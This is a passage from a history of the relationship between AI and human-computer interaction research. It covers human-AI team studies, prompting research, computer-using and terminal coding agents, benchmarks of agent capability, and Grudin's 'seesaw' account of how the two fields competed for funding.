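In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Keeping a person in charge therefore did not guarantee a better result, and with the reviews it produced a worse one. This is evidence against the simplest version of human-centred AI. It is only indirect evidence about Shneiderman's version, because most of the experiments gave people a suggestion to accept or reject, not the adjustable, visible controls he recommends. There are also reasons other than accuracy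 to keep a person in charge, such as the law or the need for somebody to be responsible.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI rather than systems that can write and converse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search, read and calculate. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

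The details changed more than the averages. Explanations were now associated with larger improvements over unaided people. Improvements were largest where the AI alone outperformed people, mainly in decision tasks. In creation tasks, people and AI performed about equally well alone. The AI agents may have misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models studied were much less capable than those of late 2026. If the 2024 pattern holds, stronger models would probably widen the gap in decision tasks between AI alone and people working with AI.

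Combinations of people and AI did better by both standards when each handled a different part of the task. Only three of the 106 experiments in the earlier analysis had divided the work in advance. The 2026 result is a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so controlled experiments are needed to test it. Still, it suggests that having a person check a machine's every answer, by far the most common arrangement in the earlier experiments, is not the best way to use either.

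## Language models and agents, 2022 to 2026

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free web page where people could exchange messages with a language model. The model was closely related to InstructGPT, which contractors had helped train by ranking its answers. Developers had been paying to use models of that kind through a programming interface since January, but the models handled each request separately unless the developer arranged otherwise. ChatGPT took earlier messages into account, so someone who found an answer too long could type "shorter" instead of starting again.

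OpenAI had trained the model for this on sample conversations in which people wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. Hidden experts had also played the machine in the Lumiere studies, but OpenAI used what its trainers wrote as training data.

A better web page would not have achieved this with an older model. An empty text box invites any request, so it works only if the program can respond sensibly to nearly all of them. GUS could discuss only a return trip to one city, and Intellect could answer only questions about company records. In 1996, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen and his colleague Don Gentner proposed an interface based on language. They expected ordinary conversation with a computer to remain science fiction for some time, so they chose a simplified language instead.

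Nielsen had also expected future interfaces to take in more data from the user, for example by tracking eye movements, but a text box takes in very little. In *Predicting the AI Interface 30 Years Ago*, Nielsen (2026) says he should have measured how much useful work an interface delivers for the effort of stating a goal. By that measure, ChatGPT advanced both AI and interface design, because one typed sentence could produce a page of work.

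### Writing prompts

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model to get a response. Although people write prompts in ordinary language, HCI researchers soon found that writing them takes training.

For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (CHI 2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues gave ten people with no AI training a tool for writing instructions to GPT-3 and asked them to design a chatbot that would talk someone through a recipe. The participants tried out ideas as they occurred to them rather than systematically, and they tended to decide from a single conversation that an instruction had worked or failed. They also wrote as if they were briefing a person. Many were reluctant to include sample dialogue, though examples often steer a model better than instructions do.

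Later models handle poorly worded instructions much better than GPT-3 did, but their replies still vary, so one reply is not enough to judge a prompt. *How to Ask the AI*, a survey from August 2026, describes how the same prompt can produce different replies and how a slight rewording can change them. It treats prompting as a skill that can challenge even experienced users.

In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) used the theory that Norman and his San Diego colleagues had developed for direct manipulation to try to explain why language models are hard to use. Language models almost remove the gulf of execution, because users no longer have to find the right command. But they may widen the gulf of evaluation, because their output is unpredictable and users have to check its facts, relevance and quality. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that there is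 also an earlier gap, between having a goal and knowing what to ask for.

Norman's model of how people use a machine has seven stages, and the second is forming an intention. Designers had mostly taken this stage for granted. Someone who clicks the "Bold" button already intends to make the text bold, and the button's designer doesn't need to know why. With a language model, the user's only action is to state the intention. Suppose someone giving a toast at a friend's retirement party types "Write a toast for Taylor". The prompt leaves out that Taylor is retiring, that the two are close friends, that the toast should last five minutes and that a joke about golf would go down well, so the model can't take these things into account. The user may not have decided some of them yet.

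Subramonyam and colleagues call this distance the gulf of envisioning, and divide it into three gaps:

- The **capability gap** is not knowing what the task should be, given what the model can do.
- The **instruction gap** is not knowing how to tell the model to do it.
- The **intentionality gap** is not knowing what output to expect, and so whether a given result is good.

A user can narrow the gulf by asking for one change after another, but this is slow for a long text. People also tend to fixate on the first version they see, so they may polish a mediocre speech and never try a different one.

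This is a theory, and the paper doesn't measure how wide the gaps are. They also arise between people, since a client briefing an architect has to cross all three, but the architect asks questions, probably before drawing anything.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes two ways researchers are trying to narrow the gulf. Some train models to understand their users better. Others have brought back direct manipulation, for instance with a visual workspace in which people connect several prompts into a chain. Nielsen wants interfaces that combine the two. He thinks language is best for large steps, such as "plan a week in Kyoto"; examples for qualities people can't name; and pointing for corrections, such as changing one face in a picture.

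### How an agent operates a computer

By 2025 companies were selling agents of the general kind Maes had described, which act for a user while the user does something else. Letizia and Firefly each did one job. The new agents could in principle use any program a person can use, because they worked through the same screen. Suppose a user asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday. The agent repeats three steps:

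1. **Observe.** It takes a picture of the screen, and a model that handles images as well as text picks out the fields and buttons.
2. **Plan.** A language model compares the screen with the user's goal and chooses the next action, such as typing "Lisbon" in the destination field.
3. **Act.** A control program carries out the action as a simulated click or keystroke, which changes the screen.

The loop ends when the model judges that it has reached the goal or needs the user. Even small error rates add up over a long loop. If an agent got each step right 99 per cent of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would complete about 60 per cent of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). An agent that detects a mistake when it next checks the screen can do much better.

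Xerox's expert system could detect little more than buttons, covers and paper. Language model agents can read everything on the screen, but they still have little information about the person using it.

### What happened when people tried agents

Shome and colleagues, whose study an earlier section described as continuing Horvitz's work, began by reviewing what companies promised for 102 products sold as AI agents. They sorted the advertised uses into three groups: operating other software, creating documents, and finding or analysing information. Ninety-eight of the products retrieved information.

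The researchers then set one task from each group: planning a three-day holiday with flights and lodging, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on one's own development. Each of the 31 participants did two of these tasks while thinking aloud, with 20 minutes for each. They used either Manus, which showed a running log of its actions beside a live view of its own computer, or OpenAI's Operator, which showed much less.

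The 31 participants in Shome and colleagues' study were impressed by the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, average ratings ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. Yet 14 participants ran into at least one operational error, and many did not realise that anything had gone wrong. When Operator failed, it usually froze without a message, and people blamed the website, their security settings or themselves. None of the participants had used an agent before, and the researchers suspect that novelty raised the scores. The ratings are a poor guide to whether people could supervise an agent.

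Some problems arose before the agent did anything. Several users were afraid to send a prompt because a poor one might set off a long run of unwanted work. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". Some users gave only the first step of the job, expecting to supply the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others tried to write a perfect prompt with every detail. These are examples of the gulf of envisioning, but with worse consequences for a poor prompt.

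Taking back control was also confusing. Both agents had a "Take Over" button. When Operator asked people to use it to sign in to Google Slides, one participant thought she was supposed to make the slides herself. Another wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". In the 1970s, Brooks's underwater arm had given its user a stop button and a way to grasp the controls at any moment.

The agents also guessed wrongly about their users. One man asked for slides about bats, and the agent, without asking what he knew, gave him a series of photographs with hardly any text, which would have suited an expert who could talk over them. An experienced traveller got advice for beginners, and someone else complained that the agent never found out whether he wanted one bed or two. On the holiday task, many people wanted to choose the flights themselves because their preferences about price, stops,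 times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another and were hard to put into words.

The CHI 97 press release, issued before the debate, summarised the case against agents as a claim that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. The participants who used the agent were divided on this. One ignored the logs because he wanted "the thing done" and did not need to know how. Another always planned trips by hand first and then compared. Some loved watching the agent's reasoning, while others found it exhausting. An agent that suits one of these users will annoy another unless it adapts to what each one prefers.

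The study had only 20 participants, who were keen on technology and used generative AI almost every day. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and agents have become much better, so the error count is out of date. The difficulties of briefing and supervising an agent depend less on the model, and a more capable agent may be harder to supervise because it does more between the user's checks.

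### The return of the command line

While these agents were learning to click, many programmers were using agents that worked through text. The programmer types a request in a terminal, a window for typed commands, and the agent replies there. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026), a poster at a CHI workshop, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix a login bug. The agent reads the relevant file, finds a missing check, shows the two lines it wants to add and asks for approval. When the user types "y", it saves the file and runs fourteen tests.

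De Masi notes that rival companies had arrived at much the same design, and gives three reasons why it works:

- Language models produce text and terminals accept text, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a picture before it can act.
- The request, the agent's explanation, its actions and the user's approval all appear in one readable record.
- People no longer need to remember commands, which was the main argument for replacing command lines with icons and menus.

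The driver in Shneiderman's 1983 example had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES, whereas a user of these agents states a goal and the program works out the steps. She can also change the plan while the agent works. In one example, an agent proposes to check email formats and password strength, and the user tells it to drop the password check and make sure usernames are unique. Horvitz would have recognised this as mixed initiative.

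The poster makes an argument, and De Masi proposes an experiment to test it, in which the same people would supervise the same task through a text record and through a replay of a graphical screen. Some of his evidence is also dated. He cites a 2024 figure that agents operating graphical screens completed 12 per cent of tasks, against 72 per cent for people. He also cites a finding that agents did 10.7 percentage points better on a programming test with a text interface that researchers had designed for them than with an ordinary Linux command line. This supports his case for text, but it also shows that agents, like people, do better when somebody designs the interface for them.

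A record of an agent's actions is transparent only to users who can understand it. When the agents in Shome and colleagues' study made slides by writing HTML, the code behind web pages, one participant lost confidence because he saw only code. Others could not tell whether "clicking element" was a step or a fault. Programmers have the training to check a coding agent's work, and automatic tests help them. Even they may stop reading the changes after approving a hundred harmless ones in a row, as the people in Parasuraman's simulator stopped checking the gauges.

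### What agents finish alone

Supervision would matter less if agents could do the whole job. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress towards this with a "time horizon". Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and find or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the person's time rather than the model's, that it completes in half of its attempts.

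In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks. These estimates have wide margins of error, partly because few people have time to do very long tasks for a test. In its January revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

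An agent that completes only half its tasks can still be useful if its results are quick enough to check. Suppose a job takes a person 27 hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and the person does the job herself whenever it fails. On average she spends 13.5 hours redoing failed jobs, so she saves time if checking a result takes less than 13.5 hours. Checking a program with good automatic tests may take minutes, while checking a building design properly might take as long as drawing it.

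*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It tests agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for its own Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

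These results make the case for automation far stronger than it was in 1997. On some tasks, an agent now does as well as a professional, at much lower cost and without supervision. Where the machine is better than the person, as in detecting fake hotel reviews, an example from Vaccaro's meta-analysis, requiring a human supervisor can raise costs and lower quality.

But most of the freelance projects still failed, and the agents are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and it's hard to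 train them this way to choose a promising research question.

Fitts's list aged because machines kept acquiring the abilities it assigned to people. A new version that gave checkable work to machines and judgement to people could age the same way. Agents also improved very quickly on the freelance projects, whose results people had to judge.

### The forecasts of 1997

Shneiderman and Maes had each made predictions that events can now test, and so had Alan Kay in 1989.

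| Forecast | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shneiderman: speech will not become the general way to operate computers | Mostly right. People talk to phones and cars, but mainly type to language models |
| Shneiderman: human-like interfaces are not the future | Wrong about conversation, right about cartoon helpers |
| Shneiderman: the future lies in displays with thousands of selectable items | Wrong for most people, who got an almost empty page |
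| Shneiderman: people will automate tasks by demonstrating them | Mostly wrong. They describe the task in words |
| Shneiderman: agents may succeed as hidden processes under a visible interface | Right for recommendations, until chat brought agents into view |
| Maes: better interfaces will not be enough, and people will have to delegate | Right, but general agents took more than 25 years |
| Maes: within a year the browser will be close to the only interface | Wrong. Phone apps later took over much of its work |
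| Maes: almost anyone will have the support staff of a privileged few | Partly right. The social revolution she expected from it is still uncertain |
| Maes: agents will always make mistakes | Right so far |
| Kay: agents will spread fastest where mistakes are easy to undo | Right. Coding agents spread early, and programmers keep old versions of their files |

Maes was closer to right than Shneiderman about how people would tell computers what they want, the main point in their dispute. Shneiderman doubted that a program could act well on a vaguely stated goal, but language models now do this routinely.

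Nielsen has graded his own forecasts from the 1990s. In a 1993 paper, he predicted that computers would infer what users wanted instead of obeying commands. In a 1996 paper, he and Gentner reversed each of Apple's design principles for the Macintosh to see what would happen. He scored 23 predictions taken from the papers' own tables, to avoid picking only flattering ones. The 12 from 1993 earned 855 out of 1,200 points and the 11 from 1996 earned 780 out of 1,100, about 71 per cent in each case.

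He gave himself 100 per cent for predicting that computers would interpret requests instead of obeying them literally, and 95 for predicting that language would play a central role. He gave himself 60 for predicting that users and computers would stop taking turns, since a chat window is strictly turn-based. His lowest score, 25, was for predicting that users would spend years learning a powerful interface. He thinks AI helps beginners most, and cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent for the least skilled. But that assistant suggested replies for the workers to send, so the study doesn't show that beginners can write good prompts.

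People tend to grade themselves generously, and Nielsen took nothing off for lateness, although the vision took 30 years to become a common product. Maes would do well by the same standard. Nielsen's explanation for the delay also favours her. He and Gentner had assumed that people would have to label and structure information before computers could use it intelligently, and neither of his papers mentions machine learning. Maes's Firefly was already learning from its users' ratings, though it learned their tastes and not their language.

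Shneiderman's principles have lasted better than his forecasts. In 1982 he defined direct manipulation by its quick, visible and reversible operations. Nielsen observes that the old Macintosh rules are coming back as requirements for agents. Users could undo a change to a file, but they cannot easily undo an email that an agent has sent or a trip it has booked, so developers are adding previews, checkpoints and requests for approval.

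### HCI research with language models

Language models also changed what HCI researchers do. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier survey by Pang and colleagues found 153 papers about language models at CHI between 2020 and 2024, with more than a fourfold increase from 2023 to 2024. The later survey covers 258 papers up to 2025, about 58 per cent of them from 2025. That leaves only about 108 from earlier years, compared with Pang's 153, so the counts depend heavily on how researchers search, but the growth is too large for this to matter.

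Mothilal and colleagues read the papers to see how they treated a model's ability to reason. In 117 of them, or 45 per cent, researchers justified building their system by citing this ability, often without examining it. Some did so for tasks such as summarising, which may not need reasoning. They usually judged the result by whether users found it helpful, and paid little attention to how training had produced the model's behaviour. Machine learning researchers would ask about the training and test the model on standard problems, but they left out much of what researchers in human-computer interaction consider essential.

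These habits clash when researchers review one another's papers. In 2025 a little over a third of the papers at UIST, a leading conference on interface technology, described systems that used a language model. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 researchers who had written such papers. They felt that reviewers trusted them less than they would have trusted researchers presenting other systems, and asked for technical tests on top of user studies. Some responded by playing down the model's part in their work. Reviewers also dismissed systems as mere "wrappers" around someone else's model, though nobody had defined the term. Most of the interviewees were students, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. Still, the organisers of CHI 2026 also reported that reviewer recruitment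 collapsed as submissions rose.

Some researchers and companies used language models in place of the people they study. Rogers and colleagues describe a firm called Synthetic Users that offers interviews with "human-like AI participants". Designers also use models to generate personas, the invented characters who represent a product's typical users. Studies with real people have also become less reliable, because many paid online participants now use language models to answer the questions.

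HCI had simulated users before language models. One was the keystroke-level model, which Card, Moran and Newell checked against 1,280 observations of people before recommending it to designers. A language model that plays a user needs the same kind of check for each new sort of product. The test is harder because the model must predict confusion as well as speed. Suchman's pair at the photocopier, for example, thought they were starting the second of three rounds. A simulated user is useful to a designer only if it can make mistakes that real users make and the designer has not thought of.

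In October 2025 a group of researchers that included Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published an open letter rejecting the use of generative AI for reflexive thematic analysis. Researchers who use this method, on which Braun and Clarke wrote a standard guide, look for patterns of meaning in material such as interviews and treat their own interpretation as part of the work. They argued that making meaning is a human practice, and that a model can't do it because it lacks consciousness and human understanding. More than 400 qualitative researchers signed the letter.

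Susanne Friese replied that nobody was proposing to replace the researcher's interpretation, and compared the letter's argument to rejecting highlighters because they "cannot interpret a text". The comparison understates the model's role because a model, unlike a highlighter, chooses which sentences to mark. If a researcher starts from the themes a model suggests, the model has already influenced her interpretation. Friese's reply is harder to dismiss when the researcher finds her own themes and then asks the model for passages that contradict them. The model then does part of the work, like Shneiderman's camera, while the researcher makes the decisions that matter to her.

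Rogers and colleagues raised the wider problem in a CHI panel in April 2026, "Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?" They wrote that advocates of human-centred AI had known what to do until generative AI began doing every kind of knowledge work, including writing "an impressive CHI paper". Around 1970, believers in thinking machines had expected them to make interface research unnecessary, whereas the panel asked how much of the research machines should now do. *The Global Impact of Generative AI on the HCI Landscape* (Freeman, Lampe and colleagues, 2026), also on the programme, dealt with the effects on teaching, jobs and funding.

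### Alignment in both directions

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Most of this work changes the AI system, for example by training it on human preferences. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), Shen, Knearem and colleagues reviewed more than 400 papers from HCI, language processing and machine learning, and concluded that this is half of the problem. They argued that people also adapt to AI systems, and that researchers should help them understand the systems, use them critically and adjust as the systems change. HCI researchers had been doing this second kind of work for decades, mostly without calling it alignment.

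A 2019 result shows why human-computer interaction and AI need each other. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, including Horvitz, reported that a more accurate program can make the people who use it do worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program gets 80 of 100 cases right and always fails on the other 20, which are all of one kind. Its user learns to recognise that kind and decides those cases herself, getting 18 right, for a combined total of 98. An update then raises the program's accuracy to 90%, but its ten mistakes now fall among the 80 cases she leaves to it. She still decides the same 20 herself, so the total drops to 70 + 18 = 88.

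The user had a correct picture of the old program, and the update made that picture wrong. Developers who look only at accuracy would release the new version. In a paper at AAAI, an AI conference, Bansal and colleagues proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. They found that this could preserve much of the user's knowledge with little loss of accuracy.

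Shome and colleagues see the same problem in users' reactions to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in 2025. These reactions are weaker evidence than Bansal's experiments, because people had many reasons to complain. But the problem is harder to manage with chatbots than it was in those experiments. A user may spend months learning where a model fails, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete overnight. There is also no list of the old model's errors to compare with the new model's.

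## How historians explain the distance between the fields

In 2009, Grudin named Eric Horvitz, who worked with Bansal on the study of updated programs, as one of the few researchers who had published in both AI and HCI. Grudin had been trying for some years to explain why there were so few. Other people who knew both fields have given different reasons. In 2026, three HCI professors used Grudin's account to argue that their own field is in a winter.

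### Grudin's account

Grudin made the argument in a 2006 column for *interactions*, the ACM's magazine about HCI. According to the extract in Nova's *About AI and HCI* (2006), he attributed the fields' different priorities, methods and standards to their sponsors and goals. Governments paid AI researchers to pursue future possibilities, while industry supported CHI's work on applications in or near widespread use.

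His 2009 article in *AI Magazine* added the cost of hardware as an explanation. CHI researchers usually took up a technology only when it was about to become affordable. Graphical interfaces, for example, had existed since the early 1960s, but CHI turned to them only after they succeeded commercially in 1985.

Grudin also made the stronger claim that the fields competed directly for money and talented people, and that HCI therefore languished when AI was in favour and thrived during AI winters. A chart in the article marks three high points for HCI, all of which he places in AI downturns: Sutherland's Sketchpad, the founding of the main HCI laboratories, and the acceptance of HCI by many computer science departments.

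The first claim could be true without this "seesaw", because researchers with different sponsors and deadlines might ignore each other even if neither group ever won a grant at the other's expense.

Grudin calls the article a social history, meaning that it follows the forces acting on researchers rather than the development of their ideas. He also says that writing history is more about adopting a perspective than being right or wrong. He counts only CHI and its journals as HCI, because he finds their separation from AI the most surprising. Human factors researchers received government money to study AI products during the 1980s boom, so a history of HCI that included them would show less distance from AI. Because the CHI conference began only in the early 1980s, he has to test the seesaw on its forerunners for the previous two decades.

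He was also a participant, having worked in AI groups at four organisations. Some of his best evidence comes from what he saw there, such as MCC turning down HCI proposals that did not promise a tenfold gain. Official records seldom include such details, but his recollections come from one side of the rivalry.

The title of Grudin's later history, *From Tool to Partner*, describes a change in the relationship between people and computers. Farooq and Grudin (2017) argue in *Human-Computer Integration* that interaction, in which people operate computers, is giving way to a partnership in which people and software both act with autonomy. If they are right, HCI researchers can no longer study an interface without studying what the software decides, and the gap between the fields should narrow. In 2009, Grudin had already called greater contact between the fields all but inevitable.

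### Explanations from ideas and attitudes

Terry Winograd, who moved from AI to HCI, thought the usual contrast between the fields was incomplete. In *Shifting viewpoints* (2006), he distinguishes a rationalistic approach from a design approach and finds both in each field. According to the blog post *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011), rationalistic researchers model people as cognitive machines, while design researchers concentrate on how a person interacts with the surrounding environment. Winograd had long seen the matter as "a battle between two competing philosophies" about what computers are best used for.

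His distinction explains disputes that Grudin's account leaves out. Newell and Card wanted a psychology for calculating how long a user would take on a task, and Carroll wanted quick observations that would improve a particular design, yet all three worked in HCI. AI had a similar dispute. SRI built the robot Shakey to model its surroundings, use that model to plan a route and then carry out the plan. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, argued that robots should get their intelligence from interacting with their environment, as insects do. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes Brooks's approach as one of several new approaches that gained ground after the expert systems boom.

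But if the deeper division runs through both fields, it cannot explain why AI and HCI have separate conferences, journals and careers. That division would more likely have put the rationalists of both fields in one community and the designers in another. Newell's career fits that pattern, but few others do.

Henry Lieberman, who built the browsing agent Letizia, blames the distance on mutual prejudice. In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities* (2009), an opinion piece in the same issue of *AI Magazine* as Grudin's article, he calls the relationship "love-hate". In his view, HCI researchers wrongly believe that AI is unreliable, and AI researchers wrongly believe that interfaces are cosmetic.

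He supports this by comparing AI's failures in interfaces with the failures of early window systems. The Xerox Star and early versions of Microsoft Windows did badly, but their developers did not conclude that windows were a bad idea. He argues that failures of AI in interfaces should not discredit AI either. People also stop calling a technique AI once it works. He gives the example of a $100 scanner that came with good software for reading printed text, a problem on which the American defence department had once spent millions. An HCI researcher who remembered the failures and no longer thought of the successes as AI would get a poor impression of AI.

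Besides prejudice, Lieberman cites evaluation methods. A program that learns from its user may need weeks to become useful, so the short laboratory comparisons common in HCI put it at a disadvantage. He recommends longer studies.

He does not survey what researchers in either field thought. He also concedes that HCI's worries had some basis, and the early history of speech systems and typed-English database programs suggests that HCI researchers often judged the products of the time correctly. If they made a mistake, it was to expect the products to stay bad. The competition Grudin describes may also have contributed to the prejudice.

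By the time Lieberman wrote, some researchers were trying to improve relations. Grudin helped to organise a CHI workshop on the subject. The workshop's description, *Usable Artificial Intelligence* (Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues, 2008), opens with Winograd's remark that people often describe the two communities as having opposing views.

The journalist John Markoff explains the split by the founders' different aims. In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, Markoff (2024) describes two laboratories near Stanford, where McCarthy was trying to replace the human mind and Engelbart was trying to extend it. This explains the 1960s better than Grudin's account does, because the Pentagon paid for both laboratories, so a difference in sponsors cannot account for the split. Markoff also notes that augmentation can replace people too, since an employer may need fewer workers when a tool makes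 each one much more capable. He now thinks the two aims may be merging, because people can direct powerful AI in ordinary language.

His account explains less about CHI, though, because many of the psychologists at its early meetings wanted to find out which of two text editors was easier to learn. They could do that without taking a position on whether machines should replace human minds.

The 2017 essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* combines Markoff's contrast with Grudin's. It describes how augmentation research often competes with AI for funding and talented researchers, and proposes a new field that would use AI to build tools for human thought. Its agreement with Grudin lends some support to his seesaw account, but the passage on competition gives no figures.

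### Testing the seesaw by decade

For HCI, the longest consistent series is the number of papers at CHI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) gives this number for every conference from 1982 to 2026. Small changes mean little, because the count depends partly on how many papers the organisers chose to accept. For AI, there are attendance and membership figures.

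| Period | AI | HCI | Does the seesaw fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | A lull around 1960, then generous ARPA funding | Sketchpad; ARPA funding for Engelbart | Only around 1960 |
| 1970s | Cuts at leading laboratories, but growing membership | New laboratories, mostly in companies | Partly |
| 1980s | A boom until late in the decade | CHI founded; 58 papers in 1983 and 54 in 1989 | Poorly |
| 1990s | Fewer grants, students and conference visitors | University posts; CHI papers rise from 46 in 1990 to 78 in 1999 | Best |
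| 2000 to 2019 | Gradual recovery, then the rise of deep learning | CHI papers rise from 72 to 702 | No |
| 2020 to 2026 | The largest boom so far | CHI papers rise from 758 to 1,703 | Not in size |

Grudin's first example, from the 1960s, is the lull in AI that helped Sutherland get time on a large computer to build Sketchpad. In his account, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik then revived government interest in science. He dates the launch to 1958, but it took place in October 1957. He may have been thinking of the American response, since the US government founded ARPA in 1958.

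The one-year error matters less than the order of events, because Sputnik flew before the lull it is supposed to have ended, whichever date one uses. It could still have had a delayed effect, since ARPA did not set up its computing office until 1962. ARPA then funded both AI and HCI. It reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, and it gave money to well-connected groups without competitive review. The same office paid for Engelbart's work, so HCI did not have to wait for AI to fail before it received funding.

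Haigh's membership figures for the ACM's AI group, described at the start of this history, are the main evidence against an AI winter in the 1970s. The group grew much faster than the ACM as a whole, which grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, so AI was attracting a larger share of computing professionals. The international AI conference of 1977 drew nearly 1,000 people, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books.

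Grudin blames AI's poor returns for ARPA's cuts, but Haigh points to a 1973 law, covering every field, that stopped the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh also writes that Britain's research council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify ending support for one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

Other writers still describe a collapse. In *Memories*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2023), who was a student at Stanford in the 1970s, recalls that the Lighthill report led to severe cuts in both countries. He was not working on AI then, and Haigh thinks it unclear whether a report about one British laboratory could have had such an effect abroad. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that AI booms "have always been followed by busts" and divides the years from 1956 to 1996 into two such cycles,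 a division taken from the Japanese AI community. The essay studies what researchers promised, which Haigh's membership figures do not measure.

The seesaw explanation depends on whether AI's losses helped HCI. Companies such as Xerox and IBM, not ARPA, funded most of the new HCI laboratories. Both fields could also expand at once because there were far more students to recruit. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

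In the 1980s AI boomed, but HCI also gained its main conference, CHI, and its first commercially successful graphical interface. The number of CHI papers hardly changed between 1983 and 1989, possibly because the AI boom held HCI back or because the organisers kept the conference small. Grudin himself writes that HCI's fortunes improved somewhat along with AI's in the early 1980s.

He also describes a journal whose history suggests that the AI boom changed what people in HCI wrote about without putting them out of work. The *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, an important outlet for HCI, began to concentrate on AI after its editor published a history of the field in 1985. By 1989 it had so much AI material that it spun off a separate journal, *Knowledge Acquisition*, which it reabsorbed in 1996, well into the next AI winter.

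Companies also paid for AI in this decade, investing heavily in expert systems. Haigh describes IBM researchers training speech recognition programs on mainframes, although IBM did not call that work AI. The division between government-funded AI and industry-funded HCI was therefore less sharp than Grudin implies in his 2006 summary.

In the 1990s the fields did move in opposite directions. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, and Haigh agrees with Grudin that AI grants became harder to get and opportunities for graduate students shrank. CHI published about 70 per cent more papers in 1999 than in 1990. Grudin's best evidence that the fields competed for people is that the number of graduate students rose in HCI while it fell in AI.

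It is much harder to show that HCI gained the money AI lost. In Grudin's own examples, an AI winter took money away from HCI. One is the redirected budget described earlier. In another, he says, researchers on cooperating AI programs who had lost their DARPA grants quietly persuaded an official at the National Science Foundation to give them a large part of its budget for collaboration systems. An associate director was dismayed to find out.

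Universities did not replace AI with HCI either. Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. The 1991 model curriculum from the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society gave AI and HCI nine lecture hours each. HCI gained its place alongside AI as computer science expanded. Haigh adds that the AI winter may have been mainly American and British, since South Korean AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

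CHI grew fastest after 2000, while AI was recovering. It published 72 papers in 2000, 302 in 2010 and 702 in 2019. Part of this growth came from Notes, four-page papers that CHI introduced in 2006 and that made up between 18 and 28 per cent of the proceedings each year until 2015. The increase is large even without them.

Attendance followed a different pattern, but it doesn't support the seesaw account either. Grudin wrote in 2009 that attendance at both CHI and AAAI had peaked years earlier and that membership of both ACM groups had declined. By then, AI researchers were spreading across about a dozen specialised conferences, and Haigh finds that total attendance at these had fully recovered by the early 2010s. Falling attendance at one conference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its field is shrinking.

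The seesaw fits one decade well, but only on some measures. There have been too few cycles to rule out coincidence, and CHI has existed for only one full AI winter. The more modest claim, that cost and sponsors kept the fields apart, is better supported. When recommender systems began to run on ordinary computers and attract ordinary users in the 1990s, researchers such as Maes, Konstan and Riedl published in both fields, as one would expect from Grudin's explanation.

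### The claim that HCI is in a winter

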